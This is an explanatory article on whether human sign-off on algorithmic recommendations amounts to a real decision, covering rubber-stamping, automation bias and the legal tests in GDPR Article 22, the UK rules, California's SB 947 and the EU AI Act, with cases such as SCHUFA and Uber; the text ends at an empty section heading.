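# User autonomy when an algorithm recommends the decision: time pressure, freedom to deviate and human review

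## What it means for an algorithm to decide in fact

Public agencies, banks, hospitals and employers use algorithms to prepare decisions about individual people. A program uses the organisation's information about an applicant, patient or borrower to produce a score, category, ranking or proposed answer. An employee then makes the decision in the organisation's name. Some of these programs are statistical models that learned from past cases, and others apply rules that people wrote. With either kind, the difficulty is that the employee formally makes the decision but may not make it in practice.

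The *user* works with the system and formally makes the decision, and the *affected person* is the person the decision is about. A *recommendation* is any output that points to an outcome, including a risk score as well as the word "refuse". A user *overrides* a recommendation when their final decision differs from it.

In a hypothetical benefits office that receives 1,000 applications a week, a tool recommends "grant" or "refuse" for each. The recommendation is wrong in 100 cases, but nobody in the office knows which. Five caseworkers sign 200 decisions each, so each of them gets about 20 files with a wrong recommendation. A caseworker who does nothing else in a 40-hour week has twelve minutes per file.

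If all five caseworkers sign whatever the tool recommends, the office sends out 100 wrong decisions, as many as it would without them. If they instead examine every file, catch 60 of the errors and introduce none of their own, the office sends out 40. An outsider who looks only at the signatures cannot tell whether the caseworkers examined the files.

In the first office, the decisions are *de facto automated*, meaning that a person formally makes them but the algorithm determines the outcome. Wagner (2019) calls this "quasi-automation" in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, an otherwise automated process in which people serve as a rubber stamp.

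### From informing to deciding

The office could install its tool in three ways. The tool could inform the caseworker by showing an applicant's declared income beside the tax record and highlighting any mismatch, leaving the caseworker to work out what follows. It could recommend a decision by displaying "refuse", which the caseworker would then confirm or change. Approval of this kind, before a decision takes effect, is called a *sign-off*. Or the tool could decide, subject to a veto, by queuing a refusal letter that goes out on Friday unless the caseworker stops it.

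The same software can fall at several points on this range. Yildiz (2021), in *The Human in Command*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, examined a decision-support tool that the start-up Councyl builds from experts' choices in hypothetical cases. For a new case, the tool displays the percentage of those experts who would probably act. On the scale of automation that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000, Yildiz placed the tool anywhere from level four, where a system suggests one option, to level seven, where it acts and only informs the user, who can still step in but has less time to do so. The level depends on how a hospital or firm sets up the tool. Yildiz treats the level as something that helps determine how much room the user has, rather than as a measure of the user's autonomy.

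A tool at the informing end can still settle a lot. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, points out in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that what appears on the screen results from a chain of automated steps, including selecting relevant data and drawing inferences from them. Wagner described something similar at Facebook, where software determined which reported posts reached a human moderator. If the benefits tool highlights mismatches in 300 files, and the caseworkers open only those and grant the rest, the tool has settled the other 700 applications without recommending anything.

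Job descriptions record what users are allowed to do, so they do not show where on the range a case falls. In 2017 the police in Durham, England, introduced a tool that sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say over custody or rehabilitation, but according to the EDPS they frequently followed the tool, and observers worried that it was in effect making the decisions. The EDPS gives no rate of agreement, and even a high rate would be ambiguous, because an officer who agrees with a score may have reached the same view independently.

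Wagner describes border searches in which police run algorithms over airline booking and social media data to pick out passengers who may be criminals. In theory, an officer is free to let such a passenger walk by. But EU border guards have on average 12 seconds to judge a traveller, according to a Frontex figure that Wagner cites, and the police also use each search to test the system, so they want flagged passengers searched even if nothing is found. Officers who later adjust the algorithm influence only future searches. Wagner bases his claim that officers follow every lead on conversations with people who know the field, and he gives no counts. The pressures he describes are real enough, but it remains unclear how completely they bind officers.

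The EDPS concludes that where users rely heavily on recommendations, the organisation should presume that the system is operating on its own and arrange oversight accordingly. Whether the law also treats the decision as automated is a separate question.

### What a user needs in order to decide

To decide in fact, a user needs time to look at the case, information about it, the competence to judge it, the authority to depart from the recommendation and the willingness to use that authority. None of these can replace another. A caseworker who has an afternoon for each file but cannot see the applicant's bank statements will miss the same errors as one who has ten seconds.

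Wagner offers seven criteria for recognising quasi-automation:

1. **Time.** The less time the user has for the task, the likelier quasi-automation is.
2. **Qualification.** The same holds the less qualified the user is.
3. **Liability.** Heavy personal liability for failures counts as a warning sign.
4. **Support.** Psychological and other help with demanding or disturbing work counts against quasi-automation.
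5. **Adaptation.** A user who must fit in with the system has less control than one whom the system serves.
6. **Information.** The user must have access to everything relevant to a correct decision.
7. **Agency.** The user must have authority to change the decision and must actually change decisions regularly.

The third criterion may seem counterintuitive, because it reflects Wagner's suspicion that an organisation may keep a person in the process mainly to have someone to blame, whereas one might expect liability to make people careful. He gives the example of drivers in partly self-driving cars, who carry the liability even though they have little chance to regain control in an emergency. They need around 10 seconds to regain basic control and 30 to 40 seconds to regain adequate control.

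Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, ask when a person who supervises a system reduces the risks it creates. They define oversight as effective if and only if the person has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Broken stop buttons and objection forms that nobody reads give people no such power; Sterz and colleagues call them "pseudo-options". Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to see the risk and what would reduce it, though this knowledge need not be perfect. People have self-control when they can choose any course open to them and carry it through, which exhaustion or an extremely dull job may prevent. Fitting intentions suit the person's role, meaning that the person wants to reduce the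 risk with due regard to everyone's interests.

Time pressure mainly undermines the second condition, because someone with a few seconds per warning cannot learn enough to judge it. Sterz and colleagues still count a worker who presses the stop button by reflex as self-controlled. In extreme cases, the chance to intervene passes before the worker can press anything.

Both accounts cover time, information and authority, but they differ on competence, liability, actual disagreement and motive. Wagner lists qualification as a criterion, while Sterz and colleagues leave competence out of their definition because it is largely a matter of knowing what to do and being able to do it, which their other conditions already cover. Their view of liability is compatible with Wagner's, but they reason differently. They argue that the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible, so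 someone who does not meet them is not morally responsible, regardless of the contract. They also think accountability can make people attentive, but can lead users who must file a report after every override to stop overriding.

The difference over how often a user must disagree with the tool matters more in practice. Wagner treats a user who very rarely disagrees as a probable rubber stamp, while Sterz and colleagues set no minimum number of interventions for a person to be effective. Which view fits depends on the tool's error rate, so an override rate is hard to interpret without it. In the benefits office, a caseworker who never overrides has let about 20 errors a week go through. If the tool were wrong only once in 1,000 cases, a perfect caseworker with 200 files a week would override it about once in five weeks, and Wagner's criterion would wrongly class that caseworker as a probable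 rubber stamp.

Only the second account includes motive. A caseworker could meet all seven of Wagner's criteria and still refuse applicants out of prejudice. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on co-design workshops, accepts the four conditions. It concedes that designers may be unable to keep out people with bad intentions, though satisfying work may make good intentions more likely.

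Oversight also depends on whether the errors are detectable, a point that both lists leave implicit and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) makes explicit. If the benefits tool goes wrong because the tax record is out of date, and the caseworker checks the recommendation against the same record, more time and better training will not help. Wagner's criteria are best suited to a first inspection, because an outsider can check most of them from rosters, contracts and logs. The conditions of Sterz and colleagues explain what has gone wrong, but applying them requires finding out what users know and want.

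### Depending on a system one cannot check

Philosophers had worked on this problem for expert systems well before current AI. In *Moral Responsibilities for Systems Development*, Jeroen van den Hoven worried that computers let people do more than they can answer for. Users may lose the ability to think for themselves about what is right and to account to others for what they did.

Rooksby (2009), in *How to be a responsible slave*, sets out the argument that van den Hoven published in 1998. Some workplaces are "epistemic niches", and four conditions define them:

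- Nobody can follow everything the computers are doing (inscrutability).
- A decision has to be made, with very little time and no outside expert to ask (pressure).
- The system may contain bugs, false assumptions or behaviour that no test would reveal (error).
- As a result, the user cannot question the system as one would question a human expert (opacity).

A user in such a niche who has good reason to trust the system, and no way to check it, is "epistemically enslaved". Such users do not know the grounds for what they accept as true, so they cannot decide for themselves what to do or fully justify it to others. Because moral autonomy partly consists in doing those things, van den Hoven concluded that these users are not morally responsible for the resulting disasters.

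Rooksby thinks this argument proves too much, because people depend in much the same way on car mechanics and on the makers of their power tools. Only the pressure condition adds anything to ordinary reliance on experts. She also argues that users are not forced to believe the system, borrowing a distinction between believing a claim and accepting it as a basis for action. An air traffic controller may see a plane heading for a runway that the computer lists as clear, doubt the computer, and still act on its information because it is usually more reliable than the controller. A caseworker can likewise believe that an applicant qualifies but sign the refusal because the tool is right nine times in ten. The caseworker can therefore still think independently, but the applicant is refused whether or not the caseworker believes the tool.

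Rooksby also objects that many users keep discretion over what to do with the information. French police officers shot and killed a driver because a computer wrongly listed his car as stolen. They may have had no way to doubt the listing, but it was not an instruction to shoot. This is a good objection for tools that inform, but it weakens as a tool moves towards recommending, because the output is then about what to do. Rooksby grants that a user who receives an order may have no reasonable alternative.

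Pozzi, Buijsman and van den Hoven (2025), in *Harmful epistemic dependence on medical machine learning and its moral implications*, restate the worry in a form that withstands much of this criticism. They consider clinicians in life-critical care who cannot assess a system's output on the spot. Going against it would mean taking a moral risk with the patient that they cannot justify at the time, so they acquire a moral obligation to comply, even though nothing compels them to believe the output. Because this obligation comes from conscientiousness, the most careful doctors may be the least free to disagree. *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, an interview study of clinicians who detect skin cancer, similarly suggests that ignoring the AI becomes hard to justify once people regard it as the expert.

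Yildiz tried to make van den Hoven's conditions measurable, replacing the fourth, opacity, with critical questioning and dividing the four into twelve sub-conditions. Yildiz then used five of the sub-conditions to survey users of the Councyl tool at two hospitals and a consulting firm. Most rated their own autonomy positively but rated its importance even higher. There were too few respondents to validate the questionnaire. It also measured perceived autonomy, and users may feel free because they have never tried to disagree with the tool.

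Van den Hoven held that users should put such a workplace right, because they have a "meta-task responsibility" to ensure that conditions allow them to do their job without causing harm. Rooksby answers that a clerk cannot find programming errors that specialists miss, and that a junior employee can hardly check the information superiors supply. She assigns the duty first to the organisation, which may delegate it if it also provides time and training. That seems right for the benefits office, where caseworkers can report that twelve minutes is too short but only management can change it.

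### Skill and values in one's own field

A person may lose autonomy at work and keep it everywhere else. In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) call the capacity for self-government within one field of skill "domain-specific autonomy" and divide it into skilled competence and values that are authentically the person's own.

Competence suffers when users get no warning that an output is bad. A radiologist who sees a patient breathe during an MRI scan knows that the image will be poor. With most AI systems, bad outputs look just like good ones, so users cannot tell when to rely on the system and when to stop and think. Over time, they may also lose the skill they need to spot bad outputs. How much this matters depends on how skilled the user already was. *Infringements of AI on Epistemic Autonomy* compares a nine-year-old and a professional editor who both use the writing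 aid Grammarly; the child has minimal autonomy, while the editor keeps a high degree of it.

Buijsman and colleagues infer that repeated use of an AI tool could shift a professional's values without the professional noticing. They cite an experiment by Vicente and Matute in which people classified medical images with help from a biased AI, and went on making errors in line with its bias after the help had stopped. The inference remains a conjecture, because the experiment tested only one unaided task straight afterwards, and a classification habit is different from a value. If it is correct, a caseworker using a tool biased against the self-employed, for example, could come to share that bias and would then sincerely agree with the tool. Neither Wagner's criteria nor a count of overrides would detect this change in values.

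### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for contrary evidence or giving it weight. Sterz and colleagues note that it is especially likely with systems that work well, because it is then rational to focus on other things. If nothing goes wrong for a while, carelessness becomes a habit. The EDPS reports a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, whatever their level of experience.

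The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) uses the term more widely, for relying too little on a machine as well as too much. The narrower sense, which covers only relying too much, is more useful because users who rely too little need different help. The entry gives an example of over-reliance from 1988, when the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes, which carried an advanced automated defence system, mistook an Iranian airliner for a military aircraft and shot it down, killing all 290 passengers. The crews of two nearby warships had identified the plane correctly but did not dispute the cruiser's identification, because they assumed its system had better information.

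People sometimes defer to an algorithm for reasons other than automation bias. A caseworker who accepts a recommendation without ever opening the file shows automation bias. Another may open the file, see the mistake and sign anyway because overrides lead to trouble with a supervisor. Their records are identical, but they need largely different remedies. A redesigned screen may help the first caseworker but will not help the second. The EDPS presents the Durham police tool as a classic case of automation bias, but the records would look the same if officers had followed it for fear of being blamed later.

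### The user's autonomy and the affected person's

Much writing on algorithms and autonomy is about the people affected by an algorithm's decisions. *Algorithms and Autonomy*, for instance, examines software that evaluates teachers, scores defendants for risk and runs ride-sharing platforms. The freedom of those people to influence what happens to them and the freedom of the user can each exist without the other.

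Even if a caseworker has unlimited time, the full file and complete freedom to override the algorithm, the applicant may never learn which income figure the office relied on or have a chance to correct it. In that case, the user decides without giving the affected person a say. Sterz and colleagues imagine a worse case, in which a racist overseer of university admissions has the same freedom and uses it to overturn high rankings for applicants of colour.

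Conversely, an office could instruct its caseworkers to sign every recommendation but let applicants see and correct their data beforehand, choose a slower route without the tool, and have a person examine their case afresh if they contest the result. The applicants would then have considerable influence, even though the caseworkers who sign would decide nothing.

NarxCare, a system used in the United States, predicts from a patient's whole history of medication purchases whether they may be misusing opioids. Those purchases can include painkillers for a sick pet. Pozzi (2023), in *Automated opioid risk scores*, argues that such systems wrong both the people involved in the decision and the people affected by it. As Buijsman and colleagues describe it, the system does not process a patient's explanation that the painkillers were for a pet, and doctors who prescribe more than it advises risk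 their licences and even prosecution. A doctor may therefore believe the patient and still not dare to write the prescription.

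## Deciding whether the law counts the decision as automated

An office that finds its caseworkers sign whatever a tool recommends still has to work out which legal rules apply. Data protection law in the EU and the UK has a category for such cases, the *solely automated decision*. A decision can fall into this category even though a person clicked the button. It falls outside the category if there was *meaningful human involvement*, which means that someone able to assess the case and change the outcome before it took effect actually assessed it.

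The classification affects whether a decision is allowed and what safeguards it requires. In the EU, an organisation may make a solely automated decision with serious effects only in a few situations. In the UK it usually may, but it must offer safeguards. In California, from July 2027, an employer may not discipline or dismiss anyone through a solely automated decision. An organisation that wrongly believes its staff are deciding will probably have met none of these requirements.

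### What Article 22 prohibits

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Its Article 22(1) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Automated processing includes profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone or predict what they will do. Applying fixed rules that a programmer wrote also counts as automated processing, so avoiding AI does not exempt an organisation from Article 22.

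Refusing a benefit has a legal effect. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without any human intervention as examples of similarly significant effects. Sorting a customer's emails into folders would not normally qualify.

Article 22(1) is worded as a right, but the EU Court of Justice reads it as a prohibition, so an organisation can breach it even if nobody complains. The prohibition does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention and contest the decision.

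### Going through the process point by point

Organisations rarely make just one decision per case. A job application may go through a filter, a score, a ranking and a shortlist before anyone meets the applicant, and it can fail at any of these. The classification therefore has to follow the case through the process:

1. List every point at which the process can filter, rank, flag or refuse a case. Include scores that come from other companies, and cases that lapse because nobody opens them.
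2. For each point, write down what happens to the affected person and whether it is serious enough for the law to apply.
3. Ask whether a person could have changed that outcome before it took effect. This requires authority, competence and access to the case.
4. Ask whether a person did assess the case. A log showing that the user opened the file is better evidence than a manual telling them to.
5. Classify each group of cases separately.

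A user who studies a file and agrees with the tool has still made the decision, so the fourth step does not require the user to have disagreed.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, looked at employers that use automated recruitment tools. These tools commonly give candidates a "fit" score based on their applications and skills tests, using weights that the recruiter sets. According to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, most employers thought their tools only supported decisions, because hiring managers reviewed the scores on a dashboard and selected candidates by hand. The evidence indicated that in practice they were using the tools to make solely automated decisions.

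In the ICO's case study, a tool rates each candidate red, amber or green and gives the manager a copy of the candidate's answers. The manager is trained to review every score, but in practice concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO classifies the rejections of the red candidates as solely automated.

Suppose, for example, that 500 people apply. The application form first rejects anyone with less than two years' experience, and amber candidates whose files nobody opens receive a rejection when the round closes.

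| Point in the round | Candidates | Could the manager change the outcome? | Did the manager assess the case? | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experience filter | 40 | No | No | Solely automated |
| Green, file read | 60 | Yes | Yes | Human |
| Amber, file read | 50 | Yes | Yes | Human |
| Amber, file never opened | 90 | Yes | No | Solely automated |
| Red, glanced at and rejected | 260 | Yes | No | Solely automated |

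The manager decided 110 cases, and the other 390 decisions were solely automated. Everyone who reached an interview did so through a human decision. An auditor who started with the people the company hired would therefore find that the manager had read all their files.

The ICO does not count people designing the scoring and choosing its weights as human involvement in the decision, because they do this long before anyone applies and it cannot change the outcome for a particular candidate. The same reasoning seems to apply to the experience filter, although the ICO acknowledges that employers may sometimes use algorithms to filter on specific criteria they set in advance.

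The ICO also gives an example of a decision that does not count as automated. A recruiter goes through all the candidates' scores, profiles and answers, can consult other material such as their CVs, and then decides on each person. This recruiter differs from the manager in the case study by giving low-scoring candidates the same attention as the others. But in a survey of 1,000 UK recruitment and personnel staff by Zinc, a company that sells background checks, 37% said that they automated rejections entirely.

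The ICO's case study gives no minimum time for a review to count as more than a glance. Ten seconds may be enough to responsibly reject a candidate who lacks a required nursing licence, but if the rejection rests on a score for "adaptability", ten seconds is too short even to find out what the candidate wrote. At the fourth step, it is therefore better to ask what the manager needed to see to judge the case, and whether they saw it, than to set a number of seconds.

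According to the ICO, an employer that finds such a gap can either change the process so that a person is meaningfully involved in the decision about each candidate, or accept that the decisions are automated and apply the legal safeguards.

### When another company's score is the decision

Scores from other companies belong on the list because of the EU Court of Justice's ruling of 7 December 2023 in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores how likely people are to pay what they owe and supplies those scores to banks and other businesses. A woman who had been unable to get a loan asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and how it had produced her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also maintained that it only informed its customers, who made the decisions themselves.

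The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract with the person. It relied on the German court's finding that a bank would almost always refuse a consumer loan if the score was too low.

The Court was concerned that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection, because the applicant could not get a proper explanation from anyone. The bank generally does not know how the agency calculated the score, and the agency, which does know, would have no duty to explain an automated decision. The Court therefore treated the score as the decision, which made the agency responsible for it.

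Under the ruling, the classification depends on the bank's general practice rather than the individual file. If the bank routinely follows the agency's score, the score can count as a solely automated decision even if a bank employee signed each refusal. The agency then needs one of the exceptions in Article 22.

The Court did not set a numerical threshold for "strongly". A bank that refuses 98 of every 100 low-scoring applicants without looking at anything else clearly meets the test. Another bank with the same refusal rate may not meet it if it examines applicants' income and existing debts before deciding. The difference is whether the bank considered anything that could have outweighed the score.

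It is also unclear how far the ruling applies to an organisation that calculates a score and uses it itself. The argument about a gap in protection is weaker in that case, because the same organisation knows the method and makes the final decision. But the worry about evasion is just as strong, since an employer could otherwise avoid Article 22 by having a manager confirm each score. The safer course is to apply the same test to an organisation's own scores.

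### When the human review is only symbolic

When an organisation can show that a person took part in every decision, the dispute may be about what that person contributed. On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on claims by drivers in the UK and Portugal whose accounts Uber had deactivated over alleged fraud. Uber said that employees in a specialist team had investigated before deciding, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021. The appeal court found that Uber had not shown that the employees' involvement was much more than symbolic. Uber had not made clear the employees' qualifications and knowledge, and it had not heard the drivers before deciding.

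In another Uber case decided the same day, the court also treated Uber's automatic matching of drivers with rides and its automatic fare setting as automated decisions. Neither would usually be called a dismissal or a refusal, which is a reason to include rankings and allocations in the list of points to check.

Three years later, the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions about drivers. According to the European Data Protection Board's notice *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's system temporarily deactivated a driver's account if it flagged possible fraud or if the driver's customer reviews were too low. If the reviews stayed low, it deactivated the account permanently. The regulator found that these automated decisions violated Article 22 and that Uber had not told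 drivers enough about them.

The case began when 171 French drivers complained to the French regulator through a human rights organisation. The regulator passed the case to the Netherlands because Uber has its European headquarters there. The EDPB dates the incidents to between 2018 and 2022, whereas Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, gives 2020 to 2022. The fine was the second-largest that any regulator had imposed under the GDPR.

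Uber called the decision wrong and the fine disproportionate. It said its current policies included human review and let drivers contest a suspension, and that it no longer relied on automated systems alone to deactivate accounts permanently. According to the EDPB, Uber has ended the violations and appealed against the fine, and there was no final judgment as of 8 October 2026. Uber's points about its current policies may affect the size of the fine, but they do not rebut the finding about what happened up to 2022.

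The temporary deactivations are more instructive for other organisations because many of them also block first and review afterwards, for example when they freeze a bank account or stop a benefit payment. A driver loses income from the moment the account closes. If an employee reviews the case two days later and restores the account, the software's decision has already cost the driver two days of income. Organisations that work this way need to classify the block separately from the review.

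The Dutch regulator sets out what it expects of reviewers in *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a draft tool for people who design and carry out reviews. Drawing on European guidelines, the regulator says that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. Reviewers have to consider all the data relevant to the decision, which may include data the algorithm did not process. If they have no room to judge whether other factors matter, the decision may still count as solely automated.

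In one of its examples, a warehouse algorithm flags an employee as an underperformer for clocking in later than colleagues. A reviewer who can see the calendar notices that the employee had a dentist's appointment. With only the clocking-in times, even a careful reviewer would confirm the flag. The outdated tax record in the benefits office posed the same problem.

In another example, an intermediary that handles claims for insurers tells its reviewers that decisions should not favour the policyholder too often. Such an instruction may hinder meaningful involvement, because the reviewers then have to consider the organisation's financial interest as well as the claim. An organisation could pass every check on training and access and still fail on this point, so the targets and emails that reviewers receive are worth reading as well as the official procedure.

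Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens presents this as a set of questions rather than a checklist, and acknowledges that reviewers have their own biases. The tool is therefore good for finding weaknesses, but a process that does well on the questions may still not satisfy a court.

### The UK: a similar test with different consequences

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten its rules on automated decisions. Article 22A of the UK GDPR, in force since 5 February 2026, says a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The ICO regards this as a clarification, because its guidance had long said that token involvement and rubber-stamping do not count. The ICO asks whether a person can exercise real influence over the decision before the organisation applies it, and whether that person has the authority, discretion and competence to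 alter it.

UK law has changed what follows when a decision counts as solely automated. An organisation no longer needs one of the three EU exceptions for most such decisions, as long as it informs people and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. If an employer in Manchester and one in Munich ran the same recruitment round with the same 390 automated rejections, the Manchester employer would need to add safeguards, while the Munich employer would first need to show that it was allowed to automate the decisions at all.

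Police and other law enforcement bodies come under parallel rules in the *Data Protection Act 2018*, which took full effect on the same day. These rules use the same definition but cover only decisions with adverse effects. An authority may withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, provided it reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. A police force could therefore act on an automated decision and involve a person later, which would be hard to defend under the ordinary rules.

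Under the Act, anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. This is close to the SCHUFA test but less strict. Strong reliance on a profile is one factor against the organisation, whereas in SCHUFA it was enough to make the score a decision. The government may also, with Parliament's approval, make regulations declaring that particular kinds of cases do or do not involve a person meaningfully, which could replace some of this judgement with fixed categories.

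### California: relying "solely" or "primarily"

EU and UK law divide decisions into two groups, so much depends on which group a decision falls into. California has added a middle group. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 947, known as the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026, having vetoed a broader bill the year before. GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces the statute, which becomes operative on 1 July 2027. The act bars employers from using automated decision systems to break employment or civil rights law, to infer an employee's protected status, or to predict that workers will exercise their legal rights and act against them for it. Its rules on human review cover only discipline and dismissal, so they would not apply to the recruitment round.

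An employer may not rely *solely* on an automated decision system for such a decision. If it relies *primarily* on the system's output, it must have a person corroborate the decision and must tell the employee that it relied primarily on the system. If that person cannot corroborate the output, or concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output for the decision. The duties to corroborate and to notify do not apply if the employer relied on the output less heavily.

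In a warehouse that scores its workers' productivity, a manager who dismisses everyone below a certain score, and looks at nothing else, relies solely on the system. A manager who starts from a low score and then checks the worker's personnel file and supervisor's evaluation relies primarily on the system, and those checks count as corroboration. A manager who dismisses a worker for a theft that colleagues witnessed, and only afterwards notices the low score, relies on the system neither solely nor primarily.

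Real cases will often be less clear, and the statute defines neither "primarily" nor "solely". The National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* expects litigation over "primarily". There could be just as much argument over "solely", because it is unclear whether a forbidden decision becomes permitted when a manager glances at a score and clicks "confirm". The duty to corroborate suggests that a click is not enough, since a manager who has not looked at any supporting information has not corroborated the score.

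The standard for corroboration is fairly low. The reviewer may use personnel files, work samples, peer reviews or witness interviews, but may instead use the data the system used to produce its output. In the Dutch example of the warehouse employee, a reviewer could confirm from the clocking-in times that the employee was late, and so corroborate the flag without learning of the dentist's appointment. California's middle group includes some decisions that an employer might otherwise describe as human, but the review it requires can be narrower than what the Dutch regulator expects.

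The rule on proof may matter more. Once it is established in an enforcement proceeding that the employer used a system to make the decision, the employer must show either that it did not rely primarily on the output or that it complied with the statute. It makes sense to put this burden on the employer because the dismissed worker does not have the logs and the employer does. But the civil penalty is only $500 per violation, and the National Law Review notes that the statute creates no separate right for workers to sue, though they might try to use an existing California law that lets employees enforce the Labor Code.

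### What the EU AI Act requires of the human overseer

The EU's AI Act focuses on the design of the system. Its human oversight duties apply to AI systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in recruitment, credit scoring, public benefits and policing. A system can be high-risk even if it only assists a person, so an organisation cannot avoid these duties by showing that its staff make the decisions.

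Article 14 is addressed mainly to the provider, the company that develops the system. It must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people in charge of oversight must, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, be able to do five things:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor how it works;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
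- decide not to use it in a given situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as their face, at least two competent people must generally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it.

Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The deployer must also monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Those logs are useful for the fourth step of the classification because they may show which files people opened.

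An organisation can comply with Article 14 of the AI Act and still make solely automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. Article 14 concerns what overseers are able to do, while Article 22 also depends on what they did in the particular case. The hiring manager in the ICO's case study might understand the tool, have full authority to reject its scores and have completed a course on automation bias. But if the manager only glanced at 260 candidates rated red before rejecting them, those rejections would still be solely automated.

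### What was in force in December 2026

In 2026 the EU was revising both laws through a package called the Digital Omnibus, and the revision of the AI Act is complete. *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a note by the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas, reports that the Council, which represents the member states' governments, gave final approval on 29 June to a regulation that postpones the high-risk obligations. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The original dates were in August 2026 and August 2027. A recruiter or bank in December 2026 therefore had another year before Articles 14 and 26 applied to its tools.

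The GDPR part of the Digital Omnibus was still under negotiation. The European Commission had proposed rewriting Article 22 to list the situations in which solely automated decisions are allowed. It also wanted to clarify that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a critical paper from the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, describes this as a move away from the general ban.

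The member states' governments seem to have rejected the idea. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups that opposed the change, welcomed its apparent removal from the Council's first draft in March (*Assessment of the first draft*, 2026). In June, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026) listed more than a dozen changes to the GDPR, none of them to Article 22. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). Neither that summary nor the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* mentions a change to Article 22.

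The European Parliament had to adopt its own position before negotiations could begin, and it had not yet done so in November. In December 2026 the existing Article 22 therefore still applied, and Parliament could still revive the Commission's version. That version would change only the rules on when an organisation may automate a decision. The test for whether a decision is solely automated would stay the same, so the point-by-point procedure would still be necessary.

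The regulators' guidance was less settled than the legislation. The ICO published *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) as a consultation draft on 31 March, and it was still a draft in June. The ICO plans to replace its older guidance with the final version and use that version as the basis for a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. The Dutch regulator took comments on its tool until 6 April 2025 and planned to publish a revised version later that year. These drafts show how the regulators think, but an organisation should check for a later version before building a process around one.

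### Presuming that a decision is automated

Each of these tests depends on a matter of degree, expressed as "meaningful", "strongly" or "primarily". The EDPS proposal from the previous section is a simpler starting point, a "presumption of automation by default" wherever users rely heavily on a tool. The EDPS does not present this as an interpretation of the law or claim that every decision-support tool is an automated decision system. The presumption brings a duty to organise better oversight, for instance with a screen that encourages users to think critically.

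If courts or legislators turned the presumption into a legal test, it could cover ordinary decision aids. A nurse relies heavily on a digital thermometer without repeating the measurement, and a caseworker relies heavily on a spreadsheet that adds up an applicant's income without redoing the sum. Worse, because people sensibly rely more on more accurate tools, improving a tool would make the law more likely to treat its users as merely approving its output. In the EU, their organisation would then need an exception from Article 22 to keep using it.

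Limiting the presumption to recommendations answers part of this objection. The thermometer supplies one fact, and the nurse still has to decide what to do about the fever. SB 947 makes a similar distinction by excluding calculators and databases from its definition of an automated decision system. The AI Act exempts some systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks, though never those that profile people.

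The spreadsheet is a harder case. If the law grants a benefit to everyone below a certain income, adding up an applicant's income may settle the application. It does not seem wrong to call that decision automated, even though the tool is simple and usually right. Article 22 already lets a legislature authorise such decisions and set safeguards.

The concern about accurate tools is better founded. Even a careful user will rarely override an accurate tool, so the organisation would have to be able to rebut the presumption with evidence that its users had assessed the cases. This would place the burden of proof roughly where SB 947 places it. The drawback is that organisations whose staff really do decide would have to keep records to prove it.

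"Relies heavily" would be no more precise as a legal definition than the words courts already struggle with, but the presumption is a sound working rule inside an organisation. It corrects the mistake the ICO found among employers, who assumed that a person was deciding and did not check. The employer in the recruitment round would start by treating all 500 outcomes as automated. It could then reclassify the 110 files its manager read, but it would have no evidence for reclassifying the other 390.

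## Measuring how much the user changes the outcome

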